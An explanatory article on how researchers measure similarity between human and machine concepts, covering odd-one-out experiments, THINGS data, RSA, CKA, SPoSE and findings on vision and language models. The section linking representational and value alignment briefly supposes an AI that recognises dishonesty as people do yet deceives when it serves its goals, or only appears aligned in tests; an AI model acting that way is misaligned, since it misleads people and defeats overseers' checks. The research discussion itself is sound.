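# Similarity between human and machine concepts, and what it means for AI safety

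## What it means for people and machines to share a concept

A concept is a way of grouping things that a person or an AI system uses to classify them, draw inferences about them and act. People group lizards with dogs, fish and other animals. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that ViT-B, a widely used image-recognition model, instead places lizards close to some plants and fruits, because the photographs share a texture, colour or background. Such models are still good at naming what a photograph shows. Researchers in psychology and machine learning study these mismatches, and some think the mismatches affect how safely people can rely on AI.

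ViT-B turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which is its representation of that image. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and two images are "close" when the distance between their points is small. Two sheep lie close together in such a space, while a sheep and a cake lie far apart (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*). The arrangement of all the points is the model's similarity space.

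People presumably have representations comparable to a model's, but nobody can read them directly, so researchers infer them from judgements. A common method is the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model receives three items and picks the one least like the other two. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish. Lampinen and Greff report that most vision models pick the cat, because background colour and texture weigh more heavily in their representations.

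*Alignment Games* (2026), a proposal for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI systems, acknowledges that whether AI systems have concepts in the full human sense is still disputed. The definition above applies either way, because it covers any grouping that guides what a system does. There is also no single definition of what makes two things alike, a point that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) credits to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A green lizard does resemble a leaf in colour, for example, but the vision model ViT-B differs from most people in which resemblances it weights most heavily.

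### Agreement on labels, disagreement on similarity

A classifier such as ViT-B computes a representation of an image and then maps that representation to a label. Its training rewards correct labels, so the network has to separate lizards, dogs and ferns well enough for a boundary to run between each pair of groups. The reward does not depend on whether lizards lie nearer to dogs or to ferns in the representation. Two networks could label every lizard, dog and fern correctly, one with lizards beside dogs and the other with lizards beside ferns, and no test of those three labels would distinguish them.

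Muttenthaler and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they gave models odd-one-out tests at different levels of generality. Ordinary classifiers came close to the level of agreement among people when the right choice depended on the boundary between specific categories. But when it depended on broad distinctions, ViT-B matched the majority human answer only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People agreed with one another on about 62% of those broad cases, so the questions were hard but far from arbitrary.

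Two systems can behave the same way without sharing representations. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with sorting programs in their survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. Quicksort and bubblesort put a list in the same order by very different steps, so no one can tell from the sorted list which program produced it. It is safer to reason from differences in behaviour, because if two systems behave differently, then their representations, their mappings from representation to behaviour, or both must differ.

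A hidden difference begins to matter when someone asks a question that the labels don't answer. Suppose a user gives the model one photograph of a lizard as its only example of "animal" and asks it to find more. A system that sorts new photographs by their distance from that example may well accept a fruit before a dog. The model is the same as before, but the new task depends on distances that did not affect the labeling task.

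Ordinary photographs also tend to hide what a system relies on. Things shaped like cats usually have cat fur, so a model that goes by texture and a person who goes by shape give the same answers. The survey's 2023 preprint warns that tests on such photographs can overstate how alike two systems are. The difference appears only with unusual images, such as one that combines the shape of one object with the surface of another.

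Equal scores can hide disagreement even on familiar kinds of material. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks that had different training histories but the same final stage of training. The two groups reached 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, but members of a pair still gave different answers on 2.7% of items, and their representations stayed measurably different. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result. The models' ratings of sentences tracked human ratings fairly well, but agreement was substantially lower on the pattern of similarities among the sentences.

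Models with similar representations can also make different predictions. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that image models trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs had nearly the same representations but made very different predictions. By three of the paper's similarity measures, the representations were even more alike on the images where the predictions disagreed. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows mathematically that how tightly outputs constrain representations depends partly on how one measures closeness between outputs and between representations.

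### Representational alignment and value alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as people intend or would endorse. Researchers broadly agree on this idea of value alignment, but *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that their exact definitions vary and are often shallow.

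Representational alignment concerns the distinctions a system draws, not how it acts on them. A system might sort honest statements from dishonest ones exactly as people do and still deceive someone when deception serves its goals. Another might act on a concept slightly different from human honesty and still behave well in every situation it meets.

A mistake about someone's concepts can lead to a mistake about their values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows about the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. More likely, the pedestrian has not noticed the lane.

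In their longer example, Alice prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she sees the building as an obstacle and buys her coffee at the restaurant instead. A machine that learns preferences by watching choices, and that assumes Alice knows every open route, will wrongly conclude that she likes the restaurant better. It makes this mistake because it lacks an accurate picture of her concepts, in this case how she divides the city into routes and obstacles. The example does not show whether the machine would also have to use those concepts in its own planning.

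Researchers mostly check value alignment by looking at behaviour. Sucholutsky and colleagues caution that researchers cannot tell from good behaviour in a constrained test whether a system will stay aligned or only appears aligned in that setting. They suggest that work on representations might help, at least as groundwork for more targeted methods.

### How psychologists mapped human concepts

Psychologists studied hidden representations long before networks like ViT-B existed. In the 1960s Roger Shepard developed multidimensional scaling, which starts from people's judgements of how similar pairs of things are. It represents each thing as a point and searches for an arrangement whose distances fit the judgements, so that things people call similar end up near each other.

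Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, tied this map to behaviour. After someone learns a response to one thing, the probability that they will give the same response to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two on the map. The probability at distance *d* is about e^(−*kd*), where *k* sets how steeply it falls. If the probability is a half at some distance, it is a quarter at twice that distance.

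Shepard derived the curve by assuming that someone who finds one berry edible supposes it belongs to some region of edible things, without knowing where that region lies or how large it is. The farther away a second berry lies, the fewer of the possible regions contain both. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the law on photographs of natural scenes and objects, using 605,019 human judgements, and found that it held. If machines generalize in anything like this way, a system with a different map will generalize from the same example to different things.

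In 1977, Amos Tversky challenged the idea that similarity works like distance. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but he pointed out that human similarity judgements can be asymmetric and depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can fit human judgements very well if one stretches or shrinks the dimensions to suit each context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* takes up this debate for image models.

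Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied how categories are structured. Much earlier work had assumed that a category is defined by a list of features, and that everything with those features belongs to it equally. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this by asking 400 students to list the attributes of everyday items, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture and fruit. In four of the categories only one attribute held for all twenty items, and in the other two none did.

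Instead, different members shared different attributes, much as some relatives share a nose and others a chin. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of items that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. Items with high totals were also the ones other people had rated as good examples of the category. In the ratings for furniture, chair came top, radio was well down the list and telephone came last.

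Some members of a category are better examples of it than others, a quality psychologists call typicality. They call the clearest examples prototypes. A robin and a penguin are both birds, but the robin is more typical. People are faster to confirm that typical items belong to a category, and children learn those items earlier. Thompson Rivers University's textbook *The Elements of Cognition* describes a study that asked people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" more than once. They changed their answers on borderline items up to 22% of the time.

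Sharing a concept takes more than agreeing on what falls under it. A machine could classify exactly the same animals as birds as people do, yet treat the penguin as the most typical bird. It might then expect an unfamiliar bird to swim.

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch warned against treating prototypes as a theory of how the mind stores categories. She argued that prototypes summarize people's judgements, and that several quite different mental mechanisms could produce the same judgements. Evans and Green (2006) similarly concluded that typicality effects are real, but that the early theories of mental representation based on them ran into problems. The same caution applies to a machine that reproduces human typicality ratings, because we cannot tell from the ratings alone how it produced them.

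Rosch also held that categories depend on who is categorizing. They give people the most information for the least effort by following regularities in the world as people perceive it, such as wings occurring with feathers more often than with fur. A dog perceives differences in smell that people miss, so the world must have a different structure for a dog. By the same reasoning, an AI system with different inputs and tasks might form categories that suit its work but match none of ours.

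### A common framework for three fields

Neuroscientists later began comparing patterns of brain activity between people and monkeys, and machine-learning researchers began comparing networks with one another and with people. These groups often asked the same question under different names, and they duplicated one another's work. The survey by Sucholutsky and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025, gave them a common way to describe their work.

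In that description, most studies have five parts. The lizard case can illustrate them:

- The data are the items under comparison, here a set of photographs.
- The systems are the two things that respond to the data, here a group of people and ViT-B.
- The measurements are what researchers record from each system, such as odd-one-out choices from the people and internal activity from the network.
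- The embeddings are the representations that researchers infer from those measurements, often as coordinates in a space.
- The alignment function is the formula that compares the two embeddings and returns a single score.

Some researchers want only a score for how similar two systems are. Others look for a shared space where they can compare the systems item by item, and still others use the score as a training signal to make one system more like the other. The framework also shows how much a reported score depends on the researchers' choices, since the same two systems can look more or less alike with different photographs or a different formula.

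### The claims about safety

Those who want machines to have human-like concepts make four claims that bear on safety:

- A system with human-like concepts generalizes better, giving good answers on more of the cases that its training did not cover.
- It is easier to interpret, because people can more readily work out what its internal states stand for.
- It is easier to predict, because people can better foresee what it will do and where it will fail.
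- It is easier to teach human values, because examples and instructions pick out the same things for the machine as they do for people.

*Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths) argues for versions of all four. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) states the last one in its strongest form, that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can try to align values.

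The opposing claim is that a system can be safe without human-like concepts and unsafe with them. On this view, safety depends on how the system behaves, which people can check or constrain even if it doesn't divide up the world as they do. Some support comes from researchers who favour representational alignment. Sucholutsky and colleagues write that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs, but that representations and outputs shape each other during learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that models with representations very unlike human ones can learn faster from a few examples than models whose representations partly match human ones.

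Sucholutsky and Griffiths nevertheless call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. This need not contradict the survey, since that passage is about outputs. A system can give the right output in every case people have checked, and they may still not know its values or, therefore, how it will behave in the next case.

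## How the match between human and machine representations is measured

Testing these claims requires a way to measure how human-like a model's representations are. Researchers infer human representations from people's judgements, so a comparison usually starts with an experiment on people, and the kind of experiment affects what the score means.

### Collecting similarity judgements

The simplest experiment shows people two items and asks them to rate the similarity, say from 1 to 7. But one person's 5 may be another's 3, and people may not know precisely how similar two things seem to them. Rating every pair also becomes impractical as the set grows, since 1,854 objects make more than 1.7 million pairs.

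In an arrangement task, participants instead drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem. A single layout of 118 pictures gives distances for 6,903 pairs. But because the screen is flat, participants can't place even four pictures so that they are all equally far from one another.

The odd-one-out task avoids rating scales. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, point out that participants only have to choose which of three things is the odd one out, so they don't need to interpret a scale in the same way or know how similar two things seem to them. The main collection of such choices covers THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*,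 gathered 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. This is a small sample, since one answer for every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion answers.

Researchers can calculate a similarity for each pair of items by counting the answers. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process drawings, uses the share of trials containing both items in which people rejected the third. If dog and cat appeared together in 50 trials and people rejected the third item in 45 of them, the pair's similarity is 0.9.

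### Scoring a model on triplets

Most vision networks have no built-in way to answer a triplet, so researchers derive an answer from the representations. They compute a similarity for each of the three pairs, find the most similar pair and choose the third item as the odd one out. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a model gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, cat and candelabra 0.2, and dog and candelabra 0.3, the answer is the candelabra.

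The model's score is the share of triplets on which its answer matches a person's. Guessing would score one third. The best achievable score is well below 100%, because people disagree. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give knife, table and candelabra as a triplet with no obvious odd one out. If half of all people pick the table, 30% the candelabra and 20% the knife, no model can match more than half of their answers.

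The noise ceiling is an estimate of this limit over many triplets. To estimate it, researchers had at least 25 people answer each of 1,000 triplets. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes one calculation, in which each person's answer is predicted from the majority vote of the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their work on levels of generality, use a ceiling of 66.67% for THINGS, and other estimates run from about 67% to 69%. Guessing scores 33.33%, so a model that scores 50% is halfway between guessing and the 66.67% ceiling.

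Calling disagreement between people "noise" is slightly misleading. When Hebart and colleagues gave participants the same triplet twice, participants repeated their answer 86.34% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their choice. Still, it suggests that a good part of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, which a single model of "the human" can't capture.

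The ceiling also depends on the question. In the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, agreement among people was 61.92% for broad distinctions, 65.92% for fine distinctions within a category and 89.21% for the boundaries between categories. Some models that the researchers had trained to imitate human judgements scored higher, reaching 68.56% on broad distinctions and 93.24% on category boundaries, but none exceeded human agreement on fine distinctions. Models could exceed human agreement because the test compared them with the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's.

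### Comparing whole tables of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 and used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with human brain scans. The two kinds of measurement share no units, but researchers can use either to build a table of how much the responses to any two pictures differ.

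A dog, a cat, a car and a lorry form six pairs. The table below ranks the pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6) for people and for two invented models.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–lorry | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog–car | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| dog–lorry | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cat–car | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| cat–lorry | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare the two rankings. It is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and *n* is the number of pairs. A result of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have the reverse order. For model A, the differences are 1, 1, 2, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71.

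That number doesn't show where the model and people disagree. Model A groups the animals together and the vehicles together, and differs from people mainly in whether it rates the dog or the cat as more like a car. Model B scores higher, at 0.83, even though it places the car nearer to the cat than to the lorry.

Scoring the models by their odd-one-out choices reverses their order. Four objects make four triplets, and model A picks the same odd one out as people in all of them. Model B differs in one. Given a cat, a car and a lorry, it picks the lorry, while people pick the cat. Rank correlation also ignores how large the differences in similarity are, so it would be the same whether people found a dog and a cat nearly identical or only a little more alike than a car and a lorry.

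### Two other indices

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables, but it uses the sizes of the entries instead of their ranks. It starts with a table of similarities for each system, *K* and *L*, and centres each one so that a constant offset in the representations makes no difference. It then measures how far the two tables vary together, a quantity called HSIC, and divides by how much each varies on its own:

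CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*))

In the standard version, a score of 1 means the two arrangements of points have the same shape, regardless of orientation or overall scale. However, the name does not fully specify the calculation. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* lists several ways to estimate HSIC and states that the choice can change the score a great deal.

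Procrustes analysis directly compares human and machine representations as two sets of points. It centres both sets, brings them to the same scale, and rotates or reflects one until matching items lie as close together as possible. The remaining distance measures the mismatch. Because rotation doesn't change the distances within a set, the procedure can't make a lizard a neighbour of a dog if it wasn't one already. Researchers can also check the remaining distance for each item to see which ones fit badly.

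*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these scores identifies the features that two systems share. It distinguishes translating one system's representations into another's from matching their concepts one to one. In its experiments, training for good translation did not reliably produce matching concepts. So two systems can score high on a geometric index even if they break the same space into different parts.

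### From millions of choices to readable dimensions

Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) is a method for finding out what people's similarity judgements depend on. It gives each item a short list of weights, fitted to predict people's odd-one-out choices. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, researchers applied it to 768 videos. They started with a table of random numbers between zero and one, with one row per video and 100 columns, and set aside 10% of the answers for testing.

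To predict a choice, the method multiplies two items' weights column by column and adds up the products, which gives the similarity *s* of the pair. The predicted probability that people keep items *a* and *b* together and reject *c* is

*e*^(*s*ab) / (*e*^(*s*ab) + *e*^(*s*ac) + *e*^(*s*bc))

Suppose a column stands for "animal", with a weight of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car, and the three have no other column in common. The similarity of dog and cat is 2, and the car's similarity to each of them is 0. The formula predicts that 79% of people will pick the car as the odd one out.

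A computer then adjusts the weights, step by step, to make people's actual choices more probable. To keep the result readable, the method doesn't allow negative weights, so one column can't cancel out another. It also applies a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero until many columns are practically empty. Researchers name the remaining columns by looking at the items with the highest weights.

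With 1.46 million answers about the THINGS objects, SPoSE produced 49 dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". With the full 4.70 million, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, for example into "plant-related" and "green". Accuracy on unseen choices was about 64% in both cases. The number of dimensions depends partly on the amount of data, so 66 cannot be taken as the number of properties the mind uses. Researchers have since applied the same method to choices made by AI models.

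### Choices that change the score

Each layer of a network has its own representation of the same image, so researchers have to choose which one to compare with human judgments. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that late layers matched human odd-one-out choices better than early ones. In ordinary classifiers, the final layer of label scores matched better than the layer before it, but the reverse was often true in networks with other training objectives. When people judge how much a distorted picture resembles the original, the middle layers of small networks tend to match their judgments best. A model may therefore have no single layer that is most human-like across tasks.

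The choice of items can matter just as much. The survey describes neurons in the language model BERT that seemed to encode song titles in one set of texts and dates of historical events in another. The survey recommends testing on varied material, including items chosen because the systems being compared are likely to disagree about them.

The survey also gives an example in which two indices give opposite results. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression, which measures how well one system's activity can be predicted from the other's, scores them as identical because both signals are present in both systems. RSA scores them as very different because the dominant signal largely determines the distances. The right index depends on whether the researcher cares about what information a system contains or how much weight it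 gives each part.

### Fitting a model to people before scoring it

Many studies adjust a model's representations before comparing them with people's. The usual adjustment is a linear map, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights chosen to reproduce human answers. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, the map has about a million weights. The researchers then score the model on images not used to fit the weights.

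Fitting changes both the models' scores and their rankings. Avitan and Golan tested 20 vision models on THINGS. With fitting, the score of a version of CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, rose from 47.8% to 59.6%. The score of SimCLR, which learned without labels, rose from 38.8% to 56.9%, moving it from 17th place to 5th.

Fitting a map before comparing is reasonable because a model may contain the distinctions that people use but give them the wrong weights, and because people differ from one another too. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also found that a map fitted to THINGS improved the match with two arrangement experiments that used other pictures, so the map had captured something general about how people judge similarity. But the model with the best score after fitting may not be the one whose own representations are most like people's.

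Avitan and Golan tested this with simulated data, so they knew which model had produced it. They first fitted each of the 20 models to 4.5 million human judgements and adjusted its answers to be about as variable as people's. Then they used one model to generate artificial answers. They fitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, to these answers from scratch and compared how well each predicted new answers. If fitted scores identify the right representation, the model that generated the data should predict best.

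With 4.2 million training triplets, the model that had generated the data came first less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, still a large experiment by most standards, it came first less than half the time. The errors were systematic, and the same version of CLIP often came first on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Fitting made the models' representations more alike, and the models whose representations changed most tended to be the hardest to identify.

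Restricting the fit made the source easier to identify but lowered the models' accuracy in predicting people. Identifying the source is harder in real experiments because the human visual system is not among the candidates. The percentages depend on this task and this set of models, but the result seems a good reason not to give much weight to a lead of a point or two between fitted models. Unfitted scores are lower but easier to interpret when comparing models.

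### Human similarity changes with the comparison

People's similarity judgments depend on which other items they see, although all these methods treat human similarity as a fixed target. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome and moonstone to be similar when the third material was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Judgments also depend on how the question is worded. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate instructions for items that look alike, items that are alike in use or function, and items that go together. A score on THINGS mostly averages over such differences, because each pair can appear with many third items and nobody tells participants which kind of similarity to use.

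*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) tried to model the effect of context directly. In one example, the task is to pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog, since the other two are vehicles. When people also see a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe, because the horse now links the cart to the dog.

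The researchers added a component that uses the context picture to change how much each feature counts. They tested it on a version of the vision model DINOv2 that had already been adjusted to match human judgements. This version scored 57.7% on its own, 59.8% with a further fit that ignored context, and 68.7% with the new component. The other five models they tested also improved.

Some of this gain comes from how the researchers built the test. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Each triplet combined those two with one of the rejected pictures, and the "correct" answer was always the rejected one. A model that never saw the central picture therefore lacked the information that determined the answer. The researchers also never asked participants whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other. The experiment supports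 the view that a fixed set of distances misses part of human similarity judgments, but it probably overstates the size of that part.

### What a high score supports

If a model reached 66.67% on THINGS without any fitting, that would be strong evidence that it relates those 1,854 objects to one another much as people do on average, but little evidence of how it arrives at those relations.

SPoSE's table of weights predicts about 64% of human choices, while the best fitted vision models in the study by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues reached 60% to 61.5%. But the table cannot process images. It holds a row of numbers for each of the 1,854 objects, so it cannot predict choices that involve a new object.

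A high similarity score on familiar objects doesn't guarantee that a vision network will represent a new object as people do. Two systems can also be alike in the layer that researchers measured but give different outputs because their later processing differs. To learn how a model handles unusual images, researchers have to test it on them, for example by checking whether it fails on the same ones as people do.

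## Similarity judgements compared: objects and their features in language and multimodal models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two AI systems the odd-one-out task on the same scale as the human experiment. The systems were ChatGPT-3.5, a language model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model that takes images as well as text. Both date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models, so the results show what fairly early systems could already do.

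Each model answered the same 4.7 million triplets that people had answered about the 1,854 THINGS objects. Gemini received photographs of the objects. ChatGPT could not take images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. The researchers then applied SPoSE to each model's answers. The same method had produced 66 readable dimensions from the human choices.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
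|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 66 dimensions on the same system's unseen choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects that the dimensions sorted into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

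The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number, so the equal counts are not a finding. Predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions.

The accuracies in the first row measure how well a model's dimensions predict that model's own choices, not how often it agrees with people. All three are well above chance, which shows that the judgements have a regular structure. When ChatGPT answered the same triplet many times, its answers varied so much that even a perfect predictor would have matched only about 65% of them. Individual people repeated their own answers much more often.

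To compare models with people directly, Du and colleagues took 48 of the objects and correlated each model's table of similarities with the human table. ChatGPT and Gemini matched the human similarities more closely than networks trained only on images did. The researchers also tested two open models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.1, which reached correlations of 0.70 and 0.51.

Those figures come from asking the models questions. When the researchers instead calculated similarities from the models' internal features, the correlations with people were 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.49 for Llama 3.1. The similarities based on Qwen2-VL's answers correlated at only 0.38 with those based on its features. Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers took those features from the component that processes images, which runs before the language component. Still, a model's answers are an uncertain guide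 to its representations, and outsiders have only the answers for closed models such as ChatGPT.

### Which dimensions matched

Like people, both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics, but the models tended to divide these groups more finely. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, for fruits and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks.

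People and the models differed most on appearance. People's choices produced dimensions for "red", "white" and "black", which neither model had. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, because you can't tell from a definition of an umbrella that the one in the photograph is red. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the actual pictures brought language models closer to people. But Gemini saw the pictures and still had no dimensions for particular colours, though it had dimensions for roundness and graininess.

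The models also relied on fewer dimensions at a time than people did. Preserving nearly all of the predictive accuracy required three to eight dimensions per object for ChatGPT, two to ten for Gemini, and seven to thirteen for people.

Du and colleagues then compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had looked at about a thousand photographs of everyday scenes. One analysis compared patterns of similarity across small patches of the brain. In that analysis, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. Another analysis used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain. There, ChatGPT's did 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly equalled them. The match was strong in regions that respond especially to faces, bodies and places.

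The brain result needs careful interpretation because neither model judged the photographs used in the scans. The researchers trained a separate system to estimate, from CLIP features, where each new photograph would fall on each dimension. They did the same for the human dimensions, so some of the resemblance between the three sets of results may come from CLIP. CLIP can't explain all of it, since dimensions derived from CLIP's own similarities matched the brain less well than Gemini's did.

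### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that vision scientists still use widely. They derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from its representations of 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. The same fitting method produced 70 dimensions from these choices and 68 from people's choices.

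Raters sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic (about what a thing is or is for) and mixed, without knowing which came from people and which from VGG-16. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. VGG-16 and the four other networks tested had far more visual and mixed dimensions, though the visual bias was smaller in CLIP, one of the four. Du and colleagues reported the opposite imbalance for ChatGPT and Gemini, which had more semantic dimensions than people did. Compared with people, image classifiers therefore seem to give too much weight to how things look, while these two chat models seem to give it too little.

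The similarity tables of VGG-16 and people correlated at 0.55, and a few individual dimensions matched at up to 0.80. But even a well-matched dimension could differ in what it covered. One VGG-16 dimension that people would naturally label "animal" gave low values to some photographs of animals and high values to cages and wire mesh, presumably because these often appear in photographs with animals. Another looked like "string" but also included other thin, curvy objects.

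Standard tools for interpreting networks had not exposed this problem. Mahner and colleagues used one method to highlight the parts of an image that drove a dimension, and another to generate new images that scored highly on it. The results of both supported the labels. The errors appeared only when they looked for images that scored high for the network and low for people, or the reverse. Anyone who names a model's internal feature by looking at its strongest examples could make the same mistake.

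The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out but relied on quite different properties. These triplets count as successes in an agreement score, but they give little reason to expect people and the model to agree on a new triplet where appearance and meaning favour different answers.

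### What a model can learn about a flower from text

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a human concept, such as that of a flower, a language model acquires by processing many sentences about flowers without ever smelling or picking one. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven of these features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it by acting with a given part of the body.

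GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini 1.0 rated the same words. These models are also old, and the researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023. At first the chatbots kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience the thing to how much "human beings" do.

The models' ratings matched people's closely for abstract features but only weakly for bodily ones. For pleasantness, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 and GPT-4's at 0.93. For actions with the foot or leg, the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations of 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

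Averages can hide how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also checked, for every model and feature, whether the model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the seven features not tied to a sense or movement, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

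The decline was smoother for some models than for others. When the researchers compared whole patterns of similarity between words, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on abstract features, but much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement than on abstract features, with no significant difference between the senses and movement.

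A plausible explanation is that text carries some kinds of information much better than others. People write about flowers at weddings and in love letters, so a model can learn from the surrounding words that flowers are pleasant, but people seldom write down which muscles they use to pick one. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the weak results on movement. They also suggest that knowledge about movement depends more on having a body.

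Text carries a surprising amount of sensory information, though. People born blind have concepts of colour that resemble those of sighted people. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensations were. From the answers they recovered the colour wheel, in which red leads through orange to yellow and back round to red, and the spiral that describes how people hear musical pitch. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned from text alone could predict human judgements and patterns of brain activity.

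ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions is compatible with this. A model may represent orange as lying between red and yellow and still not group objects by colour when judging which are alike.

Further training can also narrow the gap. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, training a model on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved its ratings of other words. Either the model had already gained much of the necessary information from text, or it learned from the ratings how people tend to fill in such questionnaires.

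### What adding images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with OpenAI's text-only GPT-3.5, and Gemini with Google's text-only PaLM. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for visual experience, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easily people can picture something. Correlations generally improved more for features that people associate more closely with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

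These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies changed other things between models and disclosed few of them. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, and found that it did about as well as GPT-4. It also struggled with finer sensory and motor features, which they cite in support of their main conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so its performance weakens the case that images produced GPT-4's gains.

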